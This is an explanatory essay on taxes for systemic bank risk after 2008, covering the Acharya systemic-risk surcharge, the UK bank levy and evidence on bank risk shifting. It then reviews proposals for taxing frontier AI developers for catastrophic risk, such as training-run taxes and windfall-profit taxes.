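# Bank Levies After 2008 as a Model for Taxing Catastrophic AI Risk

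## What harm would a tax on systemic risk price, and how would it be calculated?

Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole fails and damages the wider economy. This happened in 2008, when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, governments rescued a string of other firms, and credit became scarce. *How to Calculate Systemic Risk Surcharges* (2013), by Acharya, Pedersen and two other finance economists at New York University, reports that global output fell by 0.8% and world trade by almost 12%. Afterwards, economists and governments looked for ways to make banks pay in advance for the risk they impose on everyone else. The International Monetary Fund proposed a charge in 2010, and the United Kingdom began taxing bank liabilities in 2011.

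Advanced AI raises a similar problem. The companies that train the most capable models may be creating a risk of very large harm, and people outside those companies would suffer most of it. Economists have worked out a formula for the right tax on banks and tested part of it on data, so banking is a useful case for seeing what such a tax requires.

### What a bank's owners do not pay for

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans and securities, and borrowed 90 from depositors and other lenders to fund them. The remaining 10 is equity (also called capital), the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. Leverage is the extent to which a bank relies on borrowing instead of equity. It is usually measured as assets divided by equity, which here is ten. High leverage magnifies the owners' gains and losses. For this bank, a 5% rise in the value of the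 assets would increase equity by half, and a 10% fall would wipe it out.

Under limited liability, though, owners can lose only what they put in. Suppose the owners have put in 10, and the bank can make a bet that gains 12 or loses 20 with equal chance. On average the bet loses 4. But the owners gain 12 or lose 10, so on average they gain 1, and the lenders absorb the rest of any loss. Lenders to an ordinary company would expect this and demand a higher interest rate. Lenders to a bank have less reason to, because the government guarantees many deposits and may well rescue a big bank's other creditors too. So the bank can keep borrowing at low rates, and taxpayers may have to cover the lenders' losses.

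A bank failure can also hurt people who never dealt with the bank. This is an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on others and that whoever causes it does not pay. A driver who joins a crowded motorway creates a small one. If the extra car delays 200 others by three seconds each, they lose ten minutes in total, and the driver has no reason to care. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Here it would be a toll equal to the value of those ten minutes, and drivers whose trips are worth more than the toll would still go.

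The harm a bank's failure does to others depends heavily on when it fails. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) contrasts the failures of 2008 with that of Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings and took on all its liabilities, and the financial system carried on. *Capital Shortfall* (Acharya, Engle and Richardson, 2012) explains that other firms can take over the lending of one that runs short of equity, but not when the whole sector is short. On this view, the tax should price the shortage of equity across all banks, and each bank should pay for what it adds to that shortage.

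### The formula

Acharya and colleagues published their model in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2017. It has two dates. At the first, each bank chooses how much equity to keep, how much to borrow and what to buy. At the second, the assets pay off and the bank settles its debts. A systemic crisis occurs if the equity of all banks together is then below a set share, z, of their total assets. Above that line the economy suffers no harm. Below it, the harm grows in proportion to the missing equity. Without a tax, banks take more risk than a regulator who counted everybody's losses would choose. This tax corrects their incentives:

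τᵢ = (αᵢ × g / c) × Pr(wᵢ < 0) × ESᵢ + (e / c) × Pr(W < zA) × SESᵢ + τ₀

- τᵢ is the tax on bank i.
- αᵢ is the share of the bank's debt that the government guarantees, and g is the cost of each unit the government pays out, including the cost of raising the money through taxes.
- c is the cost to the owners of keeping one unit of money in the bank as equity.
- wᵢ is the bank's equity at the second date, so Pr(wᵢ < 0) is the probability that the bank fails.
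- ESᵢ, the expected shortfall, is how far below zero the bank's equity lies, on average, when it fails.
- W is the equity of all banks at the second date and A is their total assets, so Pr(W < zA) is the probability of a systemic crisis.
- e is the severity of a crisis: the harm to the economy from each unit of missing equity.
- SESᵢ, the systemic expected shortfall, is the average gap between the bank's target equity and its actual equity in a crisis of the whole system. The target is z times the bank's own assets.
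- τ₀ is a fixed sum that adjusts the total revenue and does not depend on what the bank does.

The part containing ES works like an insurance premium, covering the government's expected bill for guaranteed debt if this bank fails, whatever state the other banks are in. The part containing SES is the charge for systemic risk. A bank that is quite likely to fail could still owe little under it if its bad times come when other banks are healthy.

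As an example of how the systemic part works, suppose banks A and B each have assets of 100, equity of 10 and target equity of 8, but bank A holds assets that do badly in a crisis. Let the probability of a crisis be 5%, the severity 0.5 and the cost of capital 1.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 90 | 90 |
| Equity before the crisis | 10 | 10 |
| Loss in a crisis | 8 | 3 |
| Equity left | 2 | 7 |
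| Shortfall below the target of 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Systemic part of the tax | 0.15 | 0.025 |

A owes 0.05 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.15, and B owes 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025. If the units are billions of dollars, A owes $150 million and B owes $25 million. Together they owe 0.175, which equals the expected harm from a 5% chance of a crisis that costs the economy half of the 7 units of missing equity. A flat tax on borrowing would charge both banks the same and give A no reason to change what it owns. Under the systemic tax, A could save 0.125 by switching to assets like B's.

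Because the banks' shortfalls add up to the sector's shortfall, two banks that merge owe the same systemic charge as they did in total when separate. The tax can also be negative, because a bank with equity to spare in a crisis reduces the harm. Acharya and colleagues accept that such a bank "should be 'subsidized'".

The regulator needs to know the probability of a crisis, its severity and each bank's shortfall. It does not need to know what else a bank could have invested in, or how its owners feel about risk. Severity, at least, has a historical record. Acharya and colleagues cite studies that put the cost of banking crises at around 10–20% of GDP. Their own tests concern only the shortfall. In slides on the model, Pedersen, Acharya and colleagues state that they take the size of the externality and the likelihood of a crisis as given. The evidence therefore helps determine which banks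 should pay more than others, but gives little guidance on how much they should pay in total.

### Estimating a bank's shortfall from share prices

Systemic crises come once or twice a decade at most, which is too rare to average a bank's losses over dozens of them. Acharya and colleagues use ordinary bad days instead. They average the return on a firm's shares over the stock market's worst 5% of trading days in a year, about a dozen days. The average loss is the firm's marginal expected shortfall, or MES. The method comes from inside banks, where risk managers measure how much a trading desk adds to the bank's risk by the desk's losses on the bank's worst days. MES applies the same method to each bank's share of the financial system's risk.

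Getting from MES to SES takes another step. As a fraction of the bank's current equity,

SES = (target equity − current equity) / current equity + k × MES + an adjustment

The first term measures leverage, since a bank with little equity for its assets starts close to its target or below it. The factor k scales losses on a bad day up to losses in a crisis. The adjustment mainly covers costs that arise only when a firm is in serious distress, which don't appear in data from calm years. For bank A above, the leverage term is (8 − 10) / 10 = −0.2. Adding its crisis loss of 0.8 of its equity gives 0.6 of its equity, or 6 units.

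The weak point is k, because its justification assumes that extreme market shocks follow the same statistical pattern as moderately bad ones, only larger. The same researchers' surcharge chapter acknowledges that this assumption may fail, since links between firms might cause problems only in the most extreme conditions.

One test of how well the estimates did in the 2007–2009 crisis compares them with the US stress tests of 2009. The Federal Reserve examined the 19 largest banks, estimated how much more equity each would need if the economy got even worse, and required ten of them to raise a total of $74.6 billion. Across the 18 banks for which Acharya and colleagues had usable share prices, the correlation between MES and the official shortfall, relative to the bank's core capital, was 0.59, compared with 0.32 for leverage. MES alone explained about 32% of the differences in shortfall between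 banks. That estimate used share prices up to March 2009, well into the crisis. With prices from the year to September 2008, the figure fell to 18%.

The test on share prices is fairer because every input dates from before the crisis. It covers 102 US financial firms, each worth more than $5 billion in June 2007. It compares each firm's MES over the preceding year with its share performance from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average firm lost nearly half its value. MES explained about 7% of the differences between firms, leverage 24%, and the two together 27%. All three figures also allow for the type of firm. The volatility of a firm's own shares explained none of the differences.

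Bear Stearns comes first in the combined ranking, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, all of which failed or needed rescue or a buyer. But the weights on MES and leverage were fitted to the crisis losses, so nobody could have produced that exact list in June 2007. When the year of data ended in April 2007 instead of May, the effect of simple MES was no longer statistically significant, although versions that gave more weight to recent days held up better. Leverage predicted losses equally well whichever end date was used.

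The remaining test used credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. A swap's price, called its spread, rises when default looks more likely. Forty of the 102 firms had such contracts. MES was recalculated from the days in the year before the crisis when spreads for the whole group rose most. Together with leverage and the type of firm, it explained between 11% and 20% of the differences in how far spreads then rose, depending on the end date, and between 41% and 52% of the differences in share price falls. That is the strongest result in the paper, though the sample is small. The paper leaves open whether it would hold in future, since government guarantees now protect many of the lenders whose risk the spreads reflect.

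### Is it just market risk under another name?

Investors already use a measure called beta to describe how a share moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall by 1.5% when the market falls by 1%. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, argue that MES adds very little to beta. They prove that if correlation captures everything about how a firm moves with the market, then the firm's MES equals its beta times the market's average loss on its worst days. Because the market's loss is the same for every firm, ranking firms by MES is then the same as ranking them by beta. Real markets need not satisfy that assumption, so they also checked 94 large US financial firms. Between 2008 and 2010, beta explained about 95% of the differences in MES.

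This matters for a tax because a high beta does not make a firm dangerous. In the original sample of 102 firms, the highest MES belonged to IntercontinentalExchange, which runs trading exchanges and had almost no debt.

Acharya and colleagues compare MES with beta, which averages over all days, while MES uses only the worst ones. In their share price test, MES explained 6.7% of the differences and beta explained 3.6%. That margin is small, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.92 in the same data. A better defence is that they never meant MES to be used alone. Once they add leverage, IntercontinentalExchange drops from first place to sixteenth. Benoit, Colliard and colleagues (2015), in *Where the Risks Lie*, make the broader criticism that measures built on market data have no direct connection to any particular theory. That seems too harsh on SES, which is derived directly from a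 model. The problem is in getting from SES to something a regulator can observe.

A later measure, SRISK, adds leverage. It combines a firm's expected share price loss with its debts to estimate how much equity, in dollars, the firm would lack after a 40% fall in the market. Benoit and colleagues found that firms' liabilities alone explained about 83% of the differences in SRISK. If so, a simple tax on what banks owe might divide the bill in much the same way as a tax based on SRISK, at least among the largest firms, though it would still miss the difference between A and B.

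More recent work supports this. *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2024) examines 51 failures among 1,131 US banking groups between 1959 and 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank. It scores each measure on how well it separated banks that would fail within a year from those that would not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SRISK relative to the bank's market value scored 0.911, leverage at market prices alone scored 0.887, and the ratio of equity to assets in the banks' own accounts scored 0.815. Share prices seem to carry useful information, but most of it comes from what they imply about a bank's equity, not from how they move on bad days. The test also concerns the failure of individual banks, which is not quite what a systemic tax is meant to address.

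### Contribution, and the size of the bill

Mathias Drehmann, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, raises a different objection in *Comment on "How to Calculate Systemic Risk Surcharges"* (2013). He argues that the proposed surcharge measures only how far a bank takes part in a crisis, and a bank can lose money in a crisis it did little to cause. He imagines four banks that deal with the public and a fifth that only passes loans between them, so that trouble can spread only through the fifth. If the measure is the losses that each bank's nonbank creditors suffer in a crisis, the fifth bank's share is zero, because it has no such creditors. A method that averages what each bank adds to the risk of every possible group of banks gives it a positive share. SES counts missing equity instead of creditors' losses, so the fifth bank's SES would not necessarily be zero. But the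 objection still applies, because in the model a bank pays for its own shortfall and never for the shortfalls it causes at other banks.

A tax on the wrong quantity could even do harm. Löffler and Raupach show that some changes to a bank can lower its contribution to systemic risk, as measured by MES and similar measures, while raising the risk of the system. Under a tax based on these measures, a bank that made such a change would pay less tax.

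The total is also hard to set. Acharya and colleagues tried pricing systemic risk as an insurance policy that pays out if the stock market falls by 40% and the firm's equity drops below 10% of its assets. For the same 102 firms, the average price of four years' cover fell from $42.8 million in 2004 to $3.2 million in 2007, just before the crisis. Markets were unusually calm, and the formula produces lower prices when markets are calm. Drehmann calls this the "paradox of financial instability": the system looks strongest just when it is most fragile. He doubts that better statistics will solve the problem, although he grants that the measures did identify important firms.

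The paper recognizes this problem and suggests a stricter trigger in good times. Banks would also have to buy most of the insurance from the government and a small part from private companies, so that someone with money at stake has to estimate the risk. Any payout would go to the regulator, not the bank. The paper acknowledges that private insurers have a poor record here. Nearly all the specialist firms that guaranteed supposedly safe securities before 2008 were effectively insolvent when the crisis came, as was the AIG division that did the same.

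The latest review, by Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025), finds that market-based measures are better at ranking firms within a period of stress than at predicting how the whole system will fare. Acharya and colleagues would instead estimate the probability of a crisis from history, in which asset price bubbles, credit booms and large inflows of foreign capital have tended to come before banking crises.

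## What did governments charge banks after 2008, and did it make them safer?

The governments that taxed banks after 2008 mostly taxed borrowing, which they could read off a balance sheet. They did not try to estimate each bank's losses in a crisis, which the tax designed by Acharya and colleagues would require. According to *Can taxes tame the banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2015), 14 of the 27 countries then in the European Union had introduced a bank levy, an annual tax on a bank's balance sheet, by the end of 2012. Eleven of the 14 charged it on some measure of what banks owed. The US government put a similar fee in every budget proposal from 2010, but Congress had not passed it by 2015.

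### The IMF's plan

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF how the financial sector could help pay for its own rescues. *Financial Sector Taxation* (Claessens, Keen and Pazarbasioglu 2010) contains the IMF's answer. By the end of 2009, governments in the G20's advanced economies had yet to recover direct support averaging 2.8% of GDP, and the UK had yet to recover 6.1%. Lost output was far larger, at 26% of GDP in the countries that had a systemic crisis.

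The IMF proposed a "financial stability contribution", a levy on all financial institutions. A levy on banks alone might push risky business to firms that didn't pay, and investors might conclude that the government would rescue the firms that did. Each institution would pay on a broad measure of what it owed. A broad measure raises the same money at a lower rate than a narrow one and leaves banks fewer untaxed kinds of borrowing to switch to. The IMF left out equity so as not to discourage banks from building it up, and suggested a credit for the premiums that banks already pay for deposit insurance.

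The levy was meant to help pay for winding up failed banks, not for keeping them afloat. *Fair and Substantial* (Cottarelli, 2010), written for the IMF, explained that in 2008 governments could either let a big bank collapse in chaos or prop it up with public money. The IMF wanted every country to have a third option, in which an agency would take over a bank as soon as a supervisor judged it insolvent, replace its managers, and make shareholders and unsecured lenders bear losses. The bank would keep operating while the agency sold the healthy parts and closed the rest. That takes a lot of cash at short notice, and the levy would provide some of it. Without such a process for handling failed banks, banks and their lenders might treat the levy as advance payment for a bailout.

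Claessens and colleagues proposed that all institutions of the same type pay the same rate at first. They accepted that a flat rate would do nothing to make banks less risky, and planned to replace it with one that depended on risk. Ideally, a model of the links between banks would show how far one failure would spread, but no existing model captured every way a failure could spread, so they suggested scoring banks on size, complexity and connections to other firms.

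Based on past crises, the suggested target was 2–4% of GDP, which a levy averaging 0.1% would raise in about ten years in the major G20 economies. This target covers the government's costs but leaves out most of the lost output, which the tax of Acharya and colleagues would include. The IMF estimated that the expectation of a rescue cut large banks' borrowing costs by an average of 0.2 percentage points, twice the suggested levy.

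Governments disagreed about whether to keep the money as general revenue or put it into a fund. If a levy raises £100 million in general revenue, the government can borrow £100 million less. If the money instead goes into a fund that buys government bonds, total government debt stays the same, but the public sector owns £100 million of it. Net debt falls by the same amount either way, which is why Cottarelli called the choice secondary for the public finances.

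Governments disagreed mainly about how putting levy money into a dedicated fund, rather than general revenue, would affect behaviour. A fund gives the agency its own money, but it may look like money set aside for bailouts, and politicians may divert it to other uses. If the money goes into general revenue, it may simply get spent. Germany set up a fund, but the UK did not. According to a University of Birmingham briefing, the UK government needed the revenue and feared that a fund would encourage excessive risk-taking.

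A fund can also reach its target size, as the EU's did in 2024, according to Retail Banker International's *UK banking sector tax contribution to government tax receipts up 9 percent*. If charging then stops, banks lose the incentive to borrow less. Claessens and colleagues therefore wanted banks to keep paying, with the money going to general revenue.

### How the UK levy works

The main alternative to taxing banks' liabilities was to tax their risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, use this total to set the minimum capital a bank needs. *Impact Assessment of Bank Levy* (2010), by the UK's finance ministry (HM Treasury) and tax authority (HMRC), rejected this option because it could duplicate existing regulation of risky assets. The two departments instead wanted the tax to change how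 banks funded themselves, since dependence on short-term lenders had caused much of the trouble in 2008.

The UK levy starts from a bank's equity and liabilities at the end of its financial year. It leaves out Tier 1 capital, which is mostly equity, and deposits covered by deposit insurance. It also leaves out money owed to insurance policyholders and some borrowing secured on government bonds, because that borrowing carries little risk. Banks can subtract what a counterparty owes them from what they owe it, and can deduct some highly liquid assets. The levy charges half the normal rate on borrowing with more than a year to run, because those lenders can't demand their money back in a panic.

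The first £20 billion is free. The original plan was a threshold, under which a bank that crossed £20 billion would have owed tax on the whole amount. *Finance Act 2011, Schedule 19* (2011) instead gives every bank an allowance, split between short-term and long-term liabilities in proportion to their size. Here is the calculation at today's rates for a bank with £160 billion of chargeable liabilities:

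| | Short-term | Long-term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargeable liabilities | £100bn | £60bn | £160bn |
| Share of total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Allowance | £12.5bn | £7.5bn | £20bn |
| Taxable amount | £87.5bn | £52.5bn | £140bn |
| Rate | 0.10% | 0.05% | |
| Levy | £87.5m | £26.25m | £113.75m |

If this bank replaced £10 billion of short-term borrowing with long-term borrowing, it would save about £4.4 million a year. Replacing it with Tier 1 capital instead would save £9.75 million. But swapping safe mortgages for risky business loans would not change the bank's bill.

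### A rate set to hit a revenue target

HM Treasury's *Government introduces bank levy* (2011) announced that the levy would raise about £2.5 billion a year, which would help reduce the budget deficit. The Treasury called this sum a "fair contribution" for the risks banks pose, but did not explain how it had arrived at the figure. The impact assessment had listed the levy's costs and benefits as "to be quantified".

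The government first planned rates of 0.04% for 2011 and 0.07% after that. During consultation it added the allowance and widened the half rate, which reduced the expected revenue. It then raised the planned rates to 0.05% and 0.075%, which kept the expected total at £2.5 billion. In March 2011 it doubled the rate to 0.10%, and two months later it cut the rate to 0.075%, so the average for the year was 0.075%.

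The table's rates are the full rates for short-term liabilities and come from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster. Receipts up to 2017–18 come from HMRC's *PAYE, Bank Payroll Tax, Corporation Tax, Bank Levy and Bank Surcharge* (2018), and the 2024–25 figure comes from HMRC's *PAYE and corporate tax receipts from the banking sector (2025)*.

| Year | Short-term rate | Receipts in the financial year from April |
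|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.075% (average) | £1.6bn |
| 2012 | 0.088% | £1.6bn |
| 2013 | 0.130% | £2.2bn |
| 2014 | 0.156% | £2.7bn |
| 2015 | 0.210% (from April) | £3.4bn |
| 2016 | 0.180% | £3.0bn |
| 2017 | 0.170% | £2.8bn |
| 2024 | 0.100% | £1.3bn |

Between 2011 and 2015 the rate of the UK bank levy nearly tripled, but receipts only doubled. According to the OBR, forecasters overestimated the tax base at the start, and it then shrank faster than they expected. The government repeatedly raised the rate to make up the difference. A Pigouvian tax should work the opposite way, because if banks respond by borrowing less, the tax is succeeding and the harm from each remaining pound of borrowing has not gone up.

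The last increase, to 0.21%, is the clearest case. In *Bank levy* (2015), the government justified it by pointing out that banks were strengthening their balance sheets, improving their capital ratios and returning to profit. In other words, it charged banks more because they could afford it, while believing they were getting safer. It expected to raise an extra £925 million a year with no "significant economic impacts", so it evidently did not expect banks to change much in response.

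A few months later the government changed course and announced yearly cuts that brought the rate down to 0.10% by 2021, along with a new 8% surcharge on bank profits. From 2021, UK-based banks also stopped paying the levy on their overseas business. HMRC's *Bank Levy Manual* links that change to new regulation and wider changes in bank taxes, so risk may have been part of the reason.

The levy raised £1.4 billion in 2025–26, according to EconoTimes' *UK Bank Tax Debate Puts TUC's £9 Billion Revenue Estimate Before Budget* (2026). In October 2026 the government doubled the surcharge on bank profits from 3% to 6% for 15 months to help with energy bills, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. to Double Bank Corporation Tax Surcharge to 6% for 15 Months* (2026).

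The exclusions and the half rate reflect a view about which borrowing is dangerous, but the government set the level of the rate mostly according to how much money it wanted to raise.

### What the levies did to bank risk

Even a badly set rate might make banks safer. Devereux and colleagues tested this with data on 2,754 banks in 27 EU countries from 2004 to 2012. They compared changes in banks after their country introduced a levy with changes in banks of similar size in countries without one. They dropped France, Hungary and Slovenia, whose levies did not fall on borrowing. They treated Austrian banks as untaxed because Austria based its levy for 2011–2013 on 2010 balance sheets, so nothing a bank did in those years could change its bill.

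Banks that faced a levy raised their ratio of equity to assets by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of about 9%. Most of the rise came from adding equity rather than shrinking their assets, and there was no sign that they lent less. The response was large for such a small tax, with a top rate in Germany, for example, of 0.06%. But it is consistent with earlier research on corporate tax, which found that banks respond about as strongly to other tax changes that make borrowing more expensive.

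The same banks also bought riskier assets. The average risk weight of their assets rose by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 64%. For example, a bank with assets of 100, equity of 9 and risk-weighted assets of 64 has equity equal to 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets. Raising equity to 10.3 would lift that ratio to 16.1%. If risk-weighted assets also rose to 68, the ratio would reach only 15.1%, about half the improvement. In the data, the official capital ratio, which counts some other funding besides equity, rose by 0.9 percentage points from an average of about 16%.

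This is risk shifting, which means cutting the kind of risk that a tax covers while adding a kind that it does not. Devereux and colleagues trace it to the capital rules that the Treasury had relied on to deal with assets. A bank that borrows less because of the levy is further above its minimum capital ratio. It can then buy riskier assets, which tend to pay more, with less danger of breaching the minimum.

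Risk weights are an imperfect measure, partly because many large banks calculate their own and have reason to understate them. That incentive makes a rise in them harder to dismiss, and taxed banks also wrote off more bad loans. Among the roughly 120 listed banks, a levy of 0.06% reduced share price volatility by about 10%, which suggests that total risk did fall.

That fall is a less secure result than the risk shifting, which appeared in every version of the test. Southern Europe's debt crisis hit banks there in the same years, and countries in the region may have been less likely to adopt levies. When Devereux and colleagues compared banks only with others in the same part of Europe, the added asset risk cancelled the whole benefit of the extra equity.

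The study also split the banks by how much capital they had in 2008. When the levy was measured only by whether a bank's country had one, total risk fell at the well-capitalized banks and did not change at the others. The others were much larger on average, and were the ones a government would most want to make safer. When the levy was measured by the rate each bank faced, both groups showed some improvement. The improvement was almost twice as large at the well-capitalized banks, but that difference could be due to chance.

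Bailouts are one explanation, because lenders who are sure of a rescue do not charge a bank more for buying riskier assets. In Devereux and colleagues' model, a bank that is certain of a bailout completely offsets the levy by buying riskier assets.

The published version of the paper, Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2019), is a little more cautious about the benefits. The 2015 draft described the levies as successful in reducing the average bank's risk. The 2019 abstract refers only to "any reduction in total risk" and says it was mainly at banks that posed little or no threat. The data stop within a few years of the first levies, so they cannot show whether the effects lasted. As a remedy, the draft suggests adjusting the tax base for the riskiness of assets. This is close to the second stage of the IMF's plan, which a flat levy like the UK's never reached.

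### Tax the borrowing or require more equity?

Governments could have required banks to hold more equity instead of charging a levy. Claessens and colleagues explain that with perfect information, a tax and a capital requirement could produce the same result. In practice, a government that taxes borrowing can't be sure how much banks will borrow, while one that sets a minimum level of equity can't be sure how much it will cost. Uncertainty about cost is easier to accept when a small mistake about bank risk could do enormous damage. Claessens and colleagues therefore thought that regulation probably has the advantage where systemic risk is large. They still saw a role for taxes, which give the government money to use in a crisis, whereas equity protects only the bank that holds it.

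Coulter, Mayer and Vickers (2013) are more sceptical in *Taxation and Regulation of Banks to Manage Systemic Risk*. A bank does its damage by becoming insolvent, so it can't pay for the damage afterwards, whereas a factory that pollutes a river is usually still in business when it is charged.

They illustrate this with a bank that has 100 to invest. It can choose a safe asset that keeps its value, or a gamble that ends up worth 150 or nothing with equal chance. The government guarantees its deposits. Suppose the bank is funded entirely by deposits and later owes a tax of 40 on them. If the gamble succeeds, the owners repay 100, pay the tax and keep 10. If it fails, they lose nothing and the government collects no tax. So they gamble, although the gamble loses 25 on average. If the owners had to put in 50 of their own money, they would get back either 100 or nothing, an average of 50, so the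 gamble would no longer offer them a profit.

Banks must therefore pay in advance, and Coulter and colleagues show that this can amount to a capital requirement. Suppose a bank lends 100 and its owners put in 10. They could keep all 10 in the bank as equity, or keep 6 there and pay 4 into a fund that covers the bank's losses in a crisis and returns whatever is left. The bank's creditors have the same protection either way. The result depends on banks all getting into trouble together. If they fail at different times, a shared fund needs less money than the banks would need separately, as with insurance. The result also assumes that the fund invests as well as the banks would and that the government never adds money.

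A bank's owners never get back the money it pays in a levy like the UK's. A bank that lends £100 and pays a £2 levy in advance has to raise £102. If equity stays at 10% of its funding, it borrows £91.80 instead of £90 to make the same loan, so more debt could go unpaid in a crisis. The levy also makes loans more expensive, which reduces lending. If customers cut their borrowing only a little, the extra debt on each loan outweighs the fall in lending, and the levy makes a crisis worse.

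This matters little at actual rates, because a levy of 0.10% adds at most 10p to the funding needed for each £100 of loans. The argument also assumes that the share of equity stays fixed, whereas European banks raised theirs. The argument is stronger against a levy large enough to pay for a whole crisis. Coulter and colleagues would have banks pay such a levy in equity, which would make it a capital requirement.

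## Who has proposed charging AI developers for catastrophic risk?

No published proposal seems to use bank levies as a model for taxing catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm from misuse of advanced AI or loss of control over it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, robots, layoffs and much else, but no charge for catastrophic risk.

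Two proposals partly resemble a bank levy for catastrophic AI risk. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats AI as "intellectual leverage" and derives a Pigouvian tax with a term for systemic risk, but it taxes the use of AI in place of human thinking rather than the training of dangerous models. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a scheme that borrows from the way US banks pay for deposit insurance but would collect the money only after a disaster.

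### Taxing large training runs

The first proposals appeared on blogs and forums while OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. In one of them, Brian Slesinsky suggested a small tax on each request that a program sends to a language model, and compared it to a Tobin tax, a tax on currency trades. Slesinsky's tax would discourage people from leaving models to run in a loop unsupervised.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, objects that a fixed charge per request would push developers to get more out of each one, and so to train the most powerful model possible. He would instead tax training runs, charging whoever trains the model at a rate that rises faster than the model's size, data and compute (processing power). He names no rate and no use for the money, because he wants fewer giant models, not revenue. He also mentions taxing the chips, as the economist Charles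 Jones has suggested. Training runs are easier to detect than requests, and if a developer hid one, the authorities could still check later whether anyone had paid tax on the finished model. But Mowshowitz thinks any such tax would need international agreement, which would be hard to get.

Joshua Sammet and William Wale worked out a formula at a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its simplest form, whoever trains a model pays

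tax = c × number of parameters × bytes of training data

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and c is a constant that depends on the type of data. As an example, Sammet and Wale choose a tax of $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, about 200 times their estimate of the training cost. A model with a thousandth of the parameters and a thousandth of the data would owe a millionth as much, or $1,000. Small models, such as those used in medicine, would therefore owe little.

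Sammet and Wale considered a steeper tax, like the one Mowshowitz wants, but worried that it could fall too far if someone found a way to build an equally dangerous model with fewer parameters. Suppose the tax on the smallest dangerous model is $1 trillion, which nobody can pay. If someone halves the parameters needed, a tax proportional to parameter count falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but a steep enough tax could fall to $1 million. Sammet and Wale call their own tax Pigouvian, but they set the rate to make large models unaffordable rather than to match the estimated harm. They concede that it would favor established developers, because nobody could tax the models those developers had already trained. The revenue could go to a basic income, safety research or poorer countries.

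In a comment on the proposal, James Lester disputes the comparison with carbon taxes. Lester argues that a thousand drivers do about a thousand times the harm of one, but the first company to train a model more powerful than any before it adds much more risk than later companies that match it. Lester suggests a levy on any new model with at least, say, 30% as many parameters as the leading one, in proportion to the number of parameters above that threshold. If the leading model has 1 trillion parameters, the threshold is 300 billion, and the developer of a new model with 500 billion would pay for the 200 billion above it. Once the leading model has 2 trillion, the threshold is 600 billion, and the developer of another model with 500 billion would owe nothing.

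Lester would still prefer permits to a tax, because Pigouvian taxes suit problems with billions of separate polluters, while perhaps fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of reaching AGI first. An international body could simply require each of them to ask permission. This is a strong objection to all these taxes, unless they are also meant to raise revenue.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes a tax meant to track harm more closely than size does. The tax equals R × M, where R is an AI system's revenue and M measures, from 0 to 1, how badly the system's effects on the future depart from what humanity wants. The developer of a system with revenue of $10 billion and an M of 0.2 would owe $2 billion. Unlike a tax on size, this rewards a developer for making the same system safer. But someone has to measure M, and a model that causes harm during testing, before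 it has customers, has no revenue to tax.

### Changing conduct or raising money

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish three purposes of an AI tax: changing what companies do, redistributing AI's gains and costs, and paying for oversight. A corrective tax, such as a Pigouvian one, must have a base that the company can reduce, and it would work no matter what the government did with the money. A tax meant to raise revenue can fall on profits instead, at a rate that depends on how much the government wants to collect.

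Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 is of the second kind, although its language resembles bank regulation. Leddy describes the bill in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Regulators call a bank systemically important if its failure could endanger the whole financial system, but Sanders is concerned with wealth. He argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the gains. Companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund that makes yearly payments to Americans.

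The tax would give a company no reason to train safer models, because nothing it did after paying would change its bill. Austria's levy, which was based on old balance sheets, had the same defect. Public ownership could also weaken regulation. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the chunks of text that models process and generate, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax would discourage some AI use, but it would not distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones.

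Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk as an externality because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, keep the gains while everyone, including future generations, bears the danger. Even if no catastrophe happens, people have to live with the fear of one and prepare for it. For this risk, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing windfall profits, meaning profits well above a normal level. They acknowledge that such taxes "do not price particular externalities at the margin". A careless developer would pay the same as a careful one with equal profits. They suggest the taxes anyway because the largest companies gain most from large models, whose harms may be impossible to trace to any one use.

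Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so a windfall tax would currently collect nothing from three of the leading frontier developers.

A tax could instead start at a certain amount of training compute or number of parameters. Faivre and Cen call such thresholds "brittle" because companies would restructure to stay just below them. An allowance like the one in the UK bank levy could partly solve this. Developers would be taxed only on the amount above the allowance, so one just over the line would owe almost nothing and would gain little by staying below it. A developer could still split into several companies to claim several allowances, unless the law counted them as one.

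Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on, which is especially worrying when no payment can undo the damage. They also argue that when harm is hard to reverse, a corrective tax should fall early, close to the activity that causes it. A windfall tax falls only after a company has built a model and profited from it, so by their reasoning a tax on training would suit catastrophic risk better.

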